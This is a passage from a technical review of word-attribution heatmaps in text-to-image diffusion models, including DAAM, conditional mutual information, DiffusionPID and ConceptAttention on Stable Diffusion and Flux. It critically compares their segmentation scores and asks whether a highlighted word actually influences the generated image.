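Park and colleagues call their findings preliminary and note that they tested only one category and one model. The list of 34 concepts includes Color, Material, and Poses and Gestures, so other kinds of words could be tested. For example, someone could check whether a heatmap for "rusty" from the Material heads stays on the shovel.

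### One word with two meanings

Selecting heads can also separate different meanings of a word. Park and colleagues (2024) used prompts for which Stable Diffusion often generates the wrong meaning, such as "A vase in lavender color", where "lavender" can also mean the plant. They multiplied each head's map for "lavender" by twice the head's relevance to Color minus its relevance to Plants. This strengthens the word's effect in heads associated with colours and weakens or reverses it in heads associated with plants.

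They tried ten such prompts with ten images each. According to human raters, the share of misread images dropped from 63.0 to 15.9 per cent. They selected the prompts because the model often failed on them, so the figures don't apply to ambiguous words in general. For "a single rusted nut", the method removed the edible kind but failed to draw the metal part.

In the 2026 study, Park and colleagues compared heatmaps for an ambiguous word in the same image. The prompt was "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", and Stable Diffusion drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The heatmap for "mouse" from the 30 heads most relevant to Animals highlighted only the animal, and the one from the 30 heads most relevant to Electronics highlighted only the computer mouse. DAAM's heatmap highlighted both.

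The Animals heads are the right choice for outlining the animal, but DAAM's heatmap is the most complete record of where "mouse" received attention, because the other two heatmaps each leave out one of the objects. This is a single example, but OVAM's optimised tokens likewise produce a better mask without giving a better attribution.

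## Whether a highlighted word changes the image

OVAM's heatmap for "mouth" falls in a sensible place although the model never received that word, so a plausible heatmap doesn't show that the word affected the image. Tang and colleagues conclude that they proved DAAM correct as an attribution method, but their evidence is that the heatmaps matched object outlines and people found them plausible. A more direct test is to remove a word and see how the image changes.

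Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran this test on photographs with Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*. They compared DAAM with conditional mutual information (CMI), which measures how much a word helps to predict an image beyond what the rest of the prompt provides.

### The noise estimate with and without a word

Take a photograph with the caption "an elephant beside a river" and add random noise to its latent grid. Then run the U-Net on the noisy grid twice, once with the full caption and once without the word "elephant". Each run returns an estimate of the noise. Where the two estimates are the same, the word made no difference, and where they differ, it did. The CMI map squares the difference at each location and adds up the squares over many noise levels:

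CMI_j = ½ ∫ E[ ( ε̂_α(x_α | c, y) − ε̂_α(x_α | c) )_j² ] dα

Here y is the word, c the rest of the caption, j a location on the grid and ε̂ the U-Net's noise estimate. E stands for the average over random draws of noise. The noise level α is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise, so a higher α means a cleaner image. The noisy grid x_α mixes the original grid x with noise ε:

x_α = √σ(α) · x + √σ(−α) · ε, where σ(α) = 1/(1 + e^(−α))

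At α = 0 the image and the noise have equal weight, and at α = 4 the image accounts for 98 per cent of the mixture's variance.

The latent grid has four numbers per location, so the squared differences are also summed over these four. Suppose the estimate at a location on the elephant's ear is (0.5, −0.2, 0.3, 0.1) with the word and (0.3, −0.2, 0.2, 0.1) without it. The differences are 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0, and their squares sum to 0.05. If the totals at two other noise levels are 0.01 and 0.02, and the three levels are 2 apart, the integral is roughly 2 × 0.08 = 0.16, and the CMI is half of that, 0.08. If the total at a location on the river bank is 0.002 at each level, the CMI there is 0.006.

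The guidance formula uses the same kind of difference, but for the whole prompt instead of a single word.

### Why a squared difference measures information

The information a word provides about an image is the image's log probability given the full prompt minus its log probability given the prompt without that word, or log p(x | c, y) − log p(x | c). Kong and colleagues build on a 2005 information theory result that links such probabilities to the errors of the best possible denoiser. The information equals half the integral, over noise levels, of the denoiser's squared error without the word minus its squared error with the word.

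They then replace this difference of squared errors with the squared difference of the estimates. Let e be the error with the word, and d the estimate with the word minus the estimate without it. The squared error without the word is then (e + d)² = e² + 2ed + d². For the best possible denoiser, the middle term averages to zero, because if e were correlated with d, one could use d to reduce the error. Subtracting e² therefore leaves d² on average.

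The two versions agree only on average. For a single photograph, the difference of squared errors can be negative, which means that the word made the image less probable. The squared difference is never negative and varies less between random draws, so Kong and colleagues use it for their maps. A CMI map therefore shows where a word changes the estimate, but not whether the change improves it. Kong and colleagues also acknowledge that their figures could be too high or too low, because Stable Diffusion isn't the best possible denoiser.

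CMI covers every way a word can affect the estimate, including through later tokens and self-attention, whereas DAAM records only the attention to the word's own position.

CMI also takes more computation than DAAM. At 100 noise levels, a ten-word caption needs 100 runs of the U-Net with the full caption and another 100 for each word removed, or 1,100 in total. DAAM produces all ten heatmaps from a single generation. But CMI doesn't need access to the network's internals, so it could work on models without cross-attention layers, as long as their noise estimates are available.

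### A redundant word scores low

One of the photographs has a caption that includes "turboprop airplane". The CMI map for "airplane" fails to highlight the plane, because the caption still mentions a turboprop without that word, so the U-Net makes nearly the same estimate. Plain mutual information (MI) compares the estimate for "airplane" alone with the estimate for an empty prompt, and its map does highlight the plane.

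Suppose that "turboprop" alone provides 9 units of information about the image, "airplane" alone provides 8, and the two together provide 10. The mutual information (MI) of "airplane" is 8, but its conditional mutual information (CMI) given "turboprop" is only 10 − 9 = 1. The CMI of "turboprop" given "airplane" is also low, at 10 − 8 = 2. Yet removing both words would leave no mention of a plane in the prompt and lose all 10 units.

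A low CMI therefore means that the word is unnecessary as long as the others remain, though it may still have helped produce the image. "Airplane", for example, might receive a lot of attention on the plane and contribute to drawing it, even if "turboprop" would be enough on its own. In that case a bright heatmap and a dark CMI map for "airplane" would both be correct.

### Regenerating photographs with a word missing

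Kong and colleagues tested how well both kinds of map predict the effect of editing a caption. They used 100 photographs from COCO, ten for each of ten object categories, with captions that name the object. Their procedure was as follows:

1. They ran the generation process backwards, with the caption as the prompt, to turn the photograph into noise. The solver took 100 steps and made no random choices.
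2. They checked that running it forwards from this noise with the same caption recovered the photograph, which it almost always did with high fidelity.
3. They ran it forwards again from the same noise, but left out a word or replaced it with a similar one, such as "elephant" for "bear" or "table" for "bed".
4. They measured how much each pixel had changed and correlated the changes with the CMI map and the DAAM heatmap.

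Most of the photograph's detail usually survived, and only the parts related to the edited word changed, unlike in the pilot experiments that led Tang and colleagues to rule out perturbation.

The table gives the correlations, which Kong and colleagues report alongside their examples of omitted words. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean prediction no better than chance.

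| | CMI | DAAM |
|---|---|---|
| Image level: how much the photograph changes | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Pixel level: where it changes | 0.27 | 0.21 |

At the image level, each map was reduced to a single score per photograph, and these scores were compared with the total change across photographs. At the pixel level, the map was correlated with the changes within each photograph, and the correlations were averaged.

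Both methods predict the changes only weakly. At the image level, a straight-line prediction would explain about 12 per cent of the variation using CMI and 6 per cent using DAAM (the squares of their correlations). Kong and colleagues call CMI a much better predictor at this level, but the sample is only 100 photographs. Each image-level correlation therefore has a standard error of about 0.09, almost as large as the gap between them, though the error of the gap itself may be smaller because both correlations come from the same photographs. The margins printed with the correlations, 0.010 and 0.011, are too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of photographs.

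CMI should have an advantage in this test because calculating it also involves removing the word and running the same U-Net, which makes the low correlation more surprising. One reason for it is that CMI treats each noise level separately and always starts from the original photograph, whereas regeneration passes the result of each step to the next. A small difference in the first step can therefore grow until it alters the whole image. Kong and colleagues found that both maps did poorly when this happened. In one example, the pixel-level correlation was 0.25 for CMI and −0.21 for DAAM. In another, where the maps fitted the changes well, it was 0.73 for CMI and 0.77 for DAAM.

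They conclude that a word with low CMI can generally be left out with little effect, whereas a word with high CMI may change the object it names or the entire picture. A DAAM heatmap doesn't support even the first prediction.

### The hospital bed

One of Kong and colleagues' examples is a photograph of a woman in a hospital bed. DAAM's heatmap for "bed" highlights the bed, but when they left the word out of the caption, the bed stayed in the image. The CMI of "bed" was low. They explain that a woman in a hospital is presumably on a bed, so the word adds little to the rest of the caption.

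The example shows that a bright heatmap doesn't predict what happens when the word is removed. It is weaker evidence that "bed" had no influence on the original picture, because the other words may have made up for its absence, as "turboprop" can when "airplane" is removed.

The starting noise may also have helped preserve the bed, because it came from a photograph that contained one. Regenerating from such noise usually keeps most of the photograph's detail, even after an edit. Generating new images from random noise, with and without "bed" in the prompt, would show whether the rest of the caption is enough to produce a bed.

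The two maps differ partly because Kong and colleagues scaled them differently. They scaled the attention heatmaps as Tang and colleagues did, so each has a bright spot however little attention its word received. They drew the CMI maps for the edited photographs on a fixed scale, with the brightest colour at 0.15 bits per pixel, so an uninformative word has a dark map. Without its scaling, the heatmap for "bed" might also have looked faint.

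Scaling could affect the image-level correlation too. If DAAM's scores came from scaled heatmaps, they would mainly reflect the size of the highlighted area rather than the strength of the attention. The pixel-level figures don't have this problem, because multiplying a map by a constant doesn't change its correlations.

To test whether attention to "bed" affects the image, one would have to block that attention and leave every other token's vector unchanged. Park and colleagues did something similar when they reversed the attention weights in the heads most relevant to materials, and the copper disappeared from the picture. Attention can therefore affect the image, but the size of a weight doesn't show by how much.

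### The objection from language models

Tang and colleagues responded to Serrano and Smith's objection to attention weights by arguing that they had to use attention because gradients were not feasible in a diffusion model. CMI weakens this reply, because it is a slow but practical method that uses neither gradients nor attention. Kong and colleagues also measured correlations on Stable Diffusion itself, so part of the argument no longer has to rest on analogy. Their results suggest that attention predicts a word's effect to some extent, but no better than CMI on average. Kong and colleagues did not test gradients, so their results don't show whether gradients would predict the effect better than either method.

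### Outlining objects in photographs

DAAM is slightly better than CMI at outlining objects. Kong and colleagues compared the two on 6,927 pairs, each made up of a COCO photograph and an object named in its caption, covering 79 categories. For each method, they used the threshold that gave the best mIoU on these same pairs. The table gives mIoU by the number of noise levels or denoising steps.

| Method | 1 step | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
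|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | 37.9 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 35.4 |
| CMI | 21.7 | 32.3 | 33.2 | 33.6 |
| "Attention+Information" | 38.0 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 42.8 |
| Mask of the whole image | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

DAAM scores far lower here than the 62.8 that Tang and colleagues measured on generated images. One reason is that the objects are smaller. They fill an average of 15 per cent of these photographs, compared with 22 per cent of the generated images, and a mask of the whole image scores exactly that share. The model also didn't generate these photographs, so its attention may match them less closely.

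CMI maps tend to pick out details such as an elephant's eyes, ears and tusks, and leave out the plainer parts of its body. They can also include things outside the object. Kong and colleagues point out that a vapour trail, for example, helps to identify an airplane. A map that correctly showed which pixels a word is informative about would therefore score badly against a mask of the object, which is another reason not to judge attribution that way.

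According to the appendix, the third row of the table combines DAAM with the sampling scheme used for CMI, not with the CMI map itself. Ordinary DAAM on a photograph follows a chain of steps, each starting from the result of the one before. The combined method instead adds fresh noise to the original photograph at each noise level and records the attention there. Kong and colleagues don't list the caption with the word missing among its inputs, and CMI would require that caption. The 7.5-point gain therefore seems to come from giving the attention layers better images to work on, not from information about what the word changes.

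The single-step column supports this reading, since the combined method and DAAM score almost the same there. That step used a photograph with barely visible noise, and DAAM scored better with it than with 50, 100 or 200 steps, so adding steps doesn't always help when the picture already exists.

### Verbs and adjectives

In their introduction, Kong and colleagues claim that information measures locate adjectives, adverbs and verbs better than attention does. They based this claim on judging example maps by eye. The examples come from a set of 70 cases, ten for each of seven kinds of word, including verbs, adjectives, numbers and prepositions.

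The maps they praise also show mutual information (MI), not conditional mutual information (CMI). MI compares a word on its own with an empty prompt, so a good map for "running" shows which pixels the word would help to predict if it were the whole prompt, not what it adds to a full caption.

In a full caption, a highlighted word seems to change the image very little. Kong and colleagues summed mutual information (MI) and conditional mutual information (CMI) over whole images. The two measures had a correlation of 0.89 for nouns but only 0.17 for more abstract words, most of which had CMI close to zero. They attribute this to redundancy with the context, and under that hypothesis, leaving out most of these abstract words should hardly change the image. They did not report a test of this, and their correlations with edited images come from photographs chosen for object nouns.

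This seems to conflict with the rusty shovel example, where swapping the adjective changed the whole shed. But replacing "rusty" with "wooden" adds new information to the prompt, while omitting a word only removes information. Adjectives in photograph captions may also be easier to guess from context than "rusty" is from a clean shed.

A test of whole captions gives better evidence about verbs. Kong and colleagues tested whether the model could match a photograph to the correct one of two captions that differ only in word order, such as "a boy sitting on a chair" and "a chair sitting on a boy". They took the caption with more information about the image as the model's choice. Guessing would be right half the time. The choice was correct in 79 per cent of cases for "sitting on" and 87 per cent for "holding", but only 51 per cent for "to the left of" and 49 per cent for "to the right of".

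The noise estimate therefore depends on how some verbs connect their nouns, but hardly at all on which object is on the left. The better results for verbs may come partly from pairs that are easy to tell apart, because boys and chairs play very different roles in a picture. The test compares entire captions, so it does not measure where in the image a verb has its effect.

### Dividing the information between two words

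A CMI score for "airplane" doesn't show whether it is low because "turboprop" provides the same information or because neither word is informative. A later method separates these cases. Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, divide the information that two words provide about a pixel into four parts:

total = redundancy + unique to word 1 + unique to word 2 + synergy

Redundancy is the information that both words provide, and synergy is the information they provide only in combination. In the turboprop example, with no synergy, "turboprop" provides 9 units, "airplane" provides 8, and the two together provide 10, so the redundancy is 9 + 8 − 10 = 7 units. That leaves 2 units that only "turboprop" provides and 1 that only "airplane" provides. For "queen" and "crown", the redundancy map highlights the crown and the face. "Baseball" and "bat" have high synergy because together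 they make the model draw a piece of sports equipment instead of an animal.

Zawar and colleagues describe DAAM's maps as "generally very noisy" and of limited use when the model fails to draw a concept. This remark comes from their review of earlier work, not from a test. Their own maps use the same noise estimates as CMI, also from Stable Diffusion 2.1. They also propose using the method to find redundant words to drop from a prompt.

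The division depends on how redundancy is defined, and their definition brings in something unrelated to the image. Let i₁ and i₂ be the information that each word provides by itself. Let h₁ and h₂ be the words' surprisals, −log p, which are higher for rarer words and which Zawar and colleagues take from the language model BERT. Then

redundancy = min(h₁, h₂) − min(h₁ − i₁, h₂ − i₂)

Suppose "male" has a surprisal of 6 and provides 0.5 units of information about a picture, while "surgeon" has a surprisal of 9 and provides 0.8. The redundancy is 6 − min(5.5, 8.2) = 0.5, which is all the information "male" provides. It would still be 0.5 if the two words were informative about entirely different features. Whenever one word is much more common than the other, the redundancy equals the information from the more common word.

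This matters for their test of gender bias, which combined 188 occupations with "male" and "female". They treat a much higher redundancy for one gender as a sign that the model associates that gender with the occupation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the redundancy with "doctor" was 0.87 for "male" and 0.09 for "female", and with "plumber" it was 0.61 and 0.04. With "babysitter" it was 0.24 and 0.53, and with "teacher" 0.10 and 0.42. These differences fit stereotypes. But if the gender words are much more common than the names of the occupations, the scores may only show how informative "male" or "female" is about each picture, and not how much of that information it shares with the occupation.

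### Gender bias and objects outside the heatmaps

The difference between attention and influence matters when researchers use heatmaps to answer other questions. Wu and colleagues used DAAM on their "person", "woman" and "man" images to study which objects depend on the prompt and whether this varies with gender.

They used an object detector to find and outline the objects in each image, and DAAM to make a mask for each noun in the prompt, with a threshold of 0.35. They count an object as "guided" if a noun's mask covers more than 70 per cent of it. If the noun and the object are both people, 25 per cent is enough, because attention often falls only on the face. An object is "explicit" if the prompt names it and "implicit" if it does not. For the prompt "young women having a picnic at the park during daytime", this gives the following groups:

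| Group | In the prompt? | Covered by a noun's mask? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly guided | Yes | Yes | (none given for this prompt) |
| Implicitly guided | No | Yes | basket |
| Explicitly independent | Yes | No | park |
| Implicitly independent | No | No | grass |
| Hidden | Yes | Not found in the image | daytime |

In both implicit groups, the objects differed significantly between genders in every dataset, but in the other three groups, most datasets showed no significant difference. Wu and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion draws the things a prompt names fairly consistently, but relies on gender to fill in the rest.

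This conclusion hardly depends on DAAM. The list of nouns in the prompt separates explicit from implicit objects, and the results for the implicit objects are the same whether or not a heatmap covers them. Heatmap errors would move objects between the guided and independent groups but would not affect the main finding.

The labels "guided" and "independent" are harder to defend. A noun with a broad mask will cover many unrelated objects. Tang and colleagues found that, on average, about 65 per cent of a word's mask lies inside the mask of an unrelated word from the same caption. That is close to the 70 per cent that Wu and colleagues require, and their lower threshold of 0.35 makes the masks larger. An object counts as guided if any one noun covers it, so a prompt with several nouns gives it several chances to qualify. A basket could therefore count as guided by "picnic" only because both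 are near the middle of the picture.

The results for the independent group show the opposite problem, because the word for the person influenced objects outside its own mask and every other noun's mask. The images in each set of three started from the same noise, and their prompts differed only in that word, so it must have caused the differences, although Wu and colleagues describe these objects as generated solely from contextual cues. For one set of captions with Stable Diffusion 2.0, stone buildings in this group appeared only in the images for masculine prompts, while about 85 per cent of backdrops appeared in those for feminine prompts. The word could have acted through the end token, the vectors of later words or self-attention, none of which its heatmap includes.

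Wu and colleagues had people check the object detector on 100 images, but this did not cover the DAAM masks. One could test whether "picnic" causes the basket to appear by regenerating the images without the word and counting how often the basket disappears.

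## Word heatmaps in Stable Diffusion 3 and other diffusion transformers

DAAM and OVAM both rely on cross-attention layers, which only pass information from words to image locations. Stable Diffusion 3, introduced in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), has no such layers, and neither does Flux, a family of image generators from Black Forest Labs. Both replace the U-Net with a multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT), a network that processes words and image locations together. Image locations still attend to words in these models, but they also attend to each other in the same operation.

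### Words and locations in one sequence

An MM-DiT treats the image grid as a list of image tokens, one vector per location, and joins this list to the text tokens. In the version of Stable Diffusion 3 that *Seg4Diff* (2025) analysed, a 1024×1024 image becomes 64×64 = 4,096 image tokens, which share the sequence with 77 text tokens. Image and text have separate matrices for computing queries, keys and values. The layer then stacks them and runs a single attention computation:

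A = softmax([Q_image; Q_text] [K_image; K_text]ᵀ/√d), output = A [V_image; V_text]

Every token can attend to every other token, and the layer uses the results to update both the text and image vectors. The vector for "hat" therefore changes from layer to layer and can take in information from the other words and the unfinished image. In "red car", the vector for "red" can take in information about the car, which it can't do in Stable Diffusion 2, so a heatmap for "red" from a late layer may partly be a heatmap for "car".

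The grid has the same size in every layer, so a heatmap no longer has to combine coarse and fine maps.

*Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out that the parts of the network other than attention process each token separately. An image location can therefore receive information from a particular word only through attention. But as Helbling and colleagues explain, each layer also adjusts its vectors according to the denoising step and a single CLIP vector for the whole prompt, so the prompt also influences the image in a way that attention maps don't show.

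### The block that replaces the cross-attention map

The matrix A has 4,096 + 77 = 4,173 rows and as many columns, which form four blocks:

| | Image keys | Text keys |
|---|---|---|
| Image queries | Image-to-image: what locations take from each other | Image-to-text: what locations take from words |
| Text queries | Text-to-image: what words take from locations | Text-to-text: what words take from each other |

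The image-to-text block corresponds to the old cross-attention. Its column for "hat", reshaped to 64×64, gives the attention weight of "hat" at each location.

The softmax now covers the image tokens too, so a word's weight also depends on their scores. In the earlier example of a location on the monkey's back, the exponentials for the start token, "monkey" and "hat" were 54.60, 7.39 and 1.65, which gave "monkey" a weight of 0.116. If the image tokens add 100 to the total, that weight drops to 7.39/163.64, or 0.045. At a second location with the same text scores but an image total of 400, it is 0.016. The heatmap for "monkey" would be almost three times as bright at the first location, although the word matches both equally well. The ratio between "monkey" and "hat" would still be about 4.5 to 1 at both locations, so comparing two words at one location is safer than comparing one word across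 locations.

*Seg4Diff* found that image locations attend to text far more than its small share of the sequence would suggest.

The text-to-image block also contains a map for each word, but these maps describe information flowing in the opposite direction. In the examples from *Seg4Diff*, the image-to-text maps covered whole objects, while the text-to-image maps tended to cover only parts of them. *Seg4Diff* argues that this is because only image-to-text attention directly updates the image, but acknowledges that this argument is not a formal proof.

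### Concept tokens that leave the image alone

Adding "mouth" to the prompt of an MM-DiT would change the picture, because the image tokens would draw on it. ConceptAttention, the method of Helbling and colleagues, gets around this by sending extra words through the network without letting the image or the prompt attend to them. Like OVAM, it can therefore map words that are not in the prompt. It works as follows:

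1. The user lists some concepts, such as "monkey", "hat" and "sky", and a text encoder turns each into a vector, called a concept token.
2. At each layer, the matrices that normally process the prompt give each concept token a query, a key and a value.
3. The layer compares the concept's query with the keys of all image tokens and all concept tokens. The resulting weights combine their value vectors into the concept's output, o_c.
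4. The image and prompt tokens attend only to each other, as usual, so the picture stays the same. Each image location x has its own output, o_x.
5. The layer updates the concept token with the same learned weights that it uses for prompt words, so that the next layer can process it.

The heatmap compares the two kinds of output and leaves the attention weights aside:

φ[x, c] = exp(o_x · o_c) / Σ_c′ exp(o_x · o_c′)

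The sum includes every concept on the list, so the concepts' values at each location add up to 1. The final heatmap is the average over several layers. In their tests on Flux, Helbling and colleagues used the last ten of 18 layers.

Suppose each output has only two numbers, and the outputs are (1, 2) for "hat", (2, 0) for "monkey" and (−2, 1) for "sky".

| Location | Output | Products with hat, monkey, sky | Heatmap values for hat, monkey, sky |
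|---|---|---|---|
| Brim of the hat | (1, 1) | 3, 2, −1 | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 |
| Monkey's back | (1.5, 0) | 1.5, 3, −3 | 0.18, 0.82, 0.00 |
| Background | (−1, 0.5) | 0, −2, 2.5 | 0.08, 0.01, 0.91 |

The values depend on which words the user lists. If the user left out "hat" and the other outputs stayed the same, "monkey" would score 0.95 on the brim, because the only alternative would be "sky".

A token's output vector is a weighted sum of the value vectors of the tokens it attends to. If the concept "monkey" attends mostly to the monkey's locations in the image, and those locations attend to each other, the outputs for the concept and the locations will contain many of the same value vectors and so point in similar directions. This probably explains why comparing output vectors works. But the comparison measures similarity, so the heatmap, like OVAM's map for "mouth", locates a concept without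 attributing anything to a word.

### Tests on photographs

Helbling and colleagues used Flux-Schnell, a fast version of Flux, to test the heatmaps on zero-shot segmentation of photographs, which means outlining objects with a model that was never trained on outlined objects. They encoded each photograph, added a medium amount of noise and ran the network on the result. Medium noise gave better masks than very little noise, even though it hides more of the picture.

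The first dataset, ImageNet-Segmentation, has 4,276 images from 445 categories, and most of the images have one central object. The second has 930 PASCAL VOC photographs, each with a single object class. The method received the object's name, simplified where necessary ("dog" for "Maltese dog"), and a fixed list of background concepts such as "grass" and "sky". A location counted as part of the object if its value was above the heatmap's mean.

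The table gives mIoU and mean average precision (mAP), which needs no threshold and is high when locations on the object score higher than those outside it.

| Heatmap | Model | ImageNet, mIoU | ImageNet, mAP | VOC, mIoU | VOC, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.62 | 78.01 | 45.01 | 83.04 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.56 | 88.79 | 55.95 | 88.34 |
| Raw attention | Flux | 59.90 | 87.23 | 54.77 | 89.08 |
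| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.04 | 90.45 | 76.45 | 90.19 |
| Self-attention | DINO | 69.44 | 86.12 | 64.33 | 88.90 |

DINO is an image network that takes no text, yet its mIoU on ImageNet is within 2 points of ConceptAttention's. A method can do well on photographs with one central object by finding whatever stands out, so a high score on this dataset is weak evidence that a heatmap responds to the right word.

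ConceptAttention also leads by much less on mAP than on mIoU. On VOC, its lead over DAAM with Stable Diffusion XL is 20.5 points in mIoU but 1.9 points in mAP. The two methods therefore rank locations almost equally well, and much of the difference in mIoU may come from thresholding every heatmap at its mean. Tang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 of the maximum for DAAM. Using the best threshold for each method, as Kong and colleagues did for DAAM and CMI, would show how much of the lead remains.

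Photographs with several classes are a harder test because the method has to tell words apart. On 1,449 such images from VOC, Helbling and colleagues gave each location the label of its highest-scoring concept. ConceptAttention reached an mIoU of 51.39, compared with 27.04 for Flux's raw attention and 10.97 for DAAM with Stable Diffusion XL. This comparison uses no threshold, so using the mean as a threshold can't explain the gap. But it requires scores that can be compared between words, which ConceptAttention's formula produces and DAAM was not designed to produce.

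### The method and the newer model

ConceptAttention differs from DAAM in both method and model, and the results only partly separate the effects of method and model. Running DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL instead of Stable Diffusion 2 raises mIoU by 17 points on ImageNet and 11 on VOC, so the choice of model can make a large difference even among U-Nets.

ConceptAttention's lead over DAAM seems to come mainly from the method, including its scaling across concepts, rather than from the move to a transformer. On both datasets, Flux's raw attention does slightly worse than DAAM does on Stable Diffusion XL. Replacing that raw attention with ConceptAttention adds 11 points on ImageNet and 22 on VOC.

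Helbling and colleagues also compared different vectors within Flux, with and without the softmax over concepts at each location. The scores are mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation.

| Vectors compared | No softmax | Softmax over concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys (raw attention) | 49.91 | 59.90 |
| Value vectors | 29.81 | 29.68 |
| Attention outputs | 64.95 | 71.04 |

The outputs do better in both columns, so the softmax alone doesn't explain their advantage. But the raw attention may be a weak baseline, because it is computed from text queries and image keys. In the examples from *Seg4Diff*, these text-to-image maps were less complete than the image-to-text maps. Comparing the outputs with image-to-text maps from the same photographs would be fairer.

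The concept tokens need to attend to both the image and one another. The mIoU was 71.04 with both kinds of attention, 61.96 when the tokens attended only to the image, and 34.85 when they attended only to one another. Helbling and colleagues suggest that attention between concepts makes their vectors less redundant by pushing them apart.

No test applied ConceptAttention to a U-Net, so it remains open whether the method needs a transformer or just works well on this one.

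### Masks from a single layer

Attention weights can still give good masks if they come from the right layer. Yamaguchi and Yanai extracted masks from the attention between text and image in an MM-DiT (*Exploring Cross-Attention Maps in Multi-modal Diffusion Transformers for Training-Free Semantic Segmentation*). *Seg4Diff* found that the most useful layer in Stable Diffusion 3 was the ninth.

The procedure is simpler than DAAM's. It adds noise to a photograph and runs the model at one denoising step, the eighth of 28, with a prompt that lists the classes in the picture, such as "car mountain sky water". It then averages the image-to-text maps over the attention heads of one layer and labels each location with the class that has the highest weight. Individual heads often highlight parts of an object, such as a bear's ears or legs, and the average covers the whole animal.

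The table gives mIoU on five collections of photographs. DiffSegmenter and iSeg are earlier methods that combine cross-attention with self-attention in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | VOC | COCO objects | Pascal Context | ADE20K | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffSegmenter | 66.4 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 24.2 | 12.4 |
| iSeg | 82.9 | 57.3 | 39.2 | 24.2 | 24.8 |
| One layer of Stable Diffusion 3 | 89.2 | 62.0 | 49.0 | 34.2 | 26.5 |
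| One layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 86.1 | 57.8 | 43.4 | 30.7 | 23.8 |
| One layer of Flux | 83.1 | 50.6 | 38.2 | 23.9 | 17.1 |

Stable Diffusion 3 scores highest on every collection, without any mask clean-up. But Stable Diffusion 3.5 scores lower than version 3, and Flux scores below iSeg on four of the five collections, so using a transformer doesn't guarantee better masks. Since Flux has the weakest attention maps of the three, ConceptAttention's advantage over raw attention might be smaller on Stable Diffusion 3.

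The VOC scores can't be compared with those for ConceptAttention. *Seg4Diff* leaves out the background, and its prompt names only classes present in the image, so the model never has to rule out an absent class.

Rescaling the maps to run from 0 to 1 lowered the score on COCO objects from 61.8 to 57.0. Each map must have been rescaled separately, because a shared scale would not have changed which word had the highest value at a location. DAAM's coloured displays scale each word separately in much the same way.

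### Repairing hollow and leaking masks

Chakraborty and colleagues describe typical faults in masks from both methods: objects with hollow centres, labels that leak across edges, and confusion between similar concepts, such as a horse that scores as a cow. They argue that the model contains the information needed to avoid these faults, but that the methods lose it by judging each location separately, at one step, against a vector derived from a word.

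Their method, MAVISEG, makes three additions without training the model. It averages scores over several denoising steps. It also averages the image vectors that score highest for "horse" in a set of unlabelled photographs, so that it can compare each location with what horses look like as well. Finally, it lets locations with similar image vectors share their scores. If a spot in the middle of a dog scores 0.45 for "dog" and 0.55 for "sofa", but similar-looking spots average 0.90 for "dog", an equal blend raises its "dog" score to 0.675, and the spot is labelled "dog".

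Across six benchmarks, these additions raised mIoU by an average of 4.0 points for ConceptAttention's masks and 4.5 for *Seg4Diff*'s. They improve the dog's outline, but the filled-in spot now has a high value because of its neighbours, regardless of its own attention to the word.

All these tests use objects with outlines. The final version of the ConceptAttention paper extends the method to video. *Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* draws a heatmap for each video frame, which can also show words for motion, and aims to find which object moves and when.

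### Blurring the attention in one layer

*Seg4Diff* also tested whether the attention affects the image by blurring the image-to-text weights in one layer at a time and generating the image again. With the settings used, the blur replaces each token's weight at a given image location with an almost even average over five neighbouring tokens. In "monkey with hat walking", a location on the hat's brim would no longer favour "hat" over "with".

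Blurring the attention in the ninth layer of Stable Diffusion 3, the layer with the best masks, produced images that no longer matched the prompt, while blurring it in other layers mostly caused minor changes. This is probably because the ninth layer's value vectors are unusually long for text tokens compared with image tokens, so the same attention weight adds more to the image when it falls on a text token. DAAM's sum doesn't account for the length of the value vectors.

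This is better evidence of influence than any match between a heatmap and an object's outline, but it concerns a whole layer. The blur changes the attention to every word at every location, so it doesn't show that "hat" has its effect where its heatmap is bright. The blur may also change how strongly the words affect the image overall. If the start token has a very large weight, as it does in Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaging moves much of that weight to the first two words of the prompt. One could test the heatmap itself by weakening only the attention to "hat", first inside the highlighted area and then over an equally large area outside it.

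Results from padding tokens are a reason to interpret word heatmaps cautiously. When *Seg4Diff* replaced the entire prompt with padding, the maps of individual padding tokens still outlined coherent objects and parts of objects. These tokens don't refer to anything, but they can receive information from the image at every layer, and by the ninth layer each may resemble one region of the image. A word's map could likewise owe some of its neat outline to image information in the word's token.

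*Seg4Diff* also trained Stable Diffusion 3 on 10,000 images with masks, rewarding the ninth layer for attention maps that fit the masks. If better maps lead to better pictures, the trained model should follow prompts more closely. On COCO captions, its CLIP score for the match between image and text rose from 26.06 to 26.23, and it bound colours and textures to objects slightly better, but its score for placing objects in the right positions fell from 0.244 to 0.230. These changes are relative to the original model, so the small gains could also come from the extra training images. A comparison with a model trained on the same images without the reward would test this.
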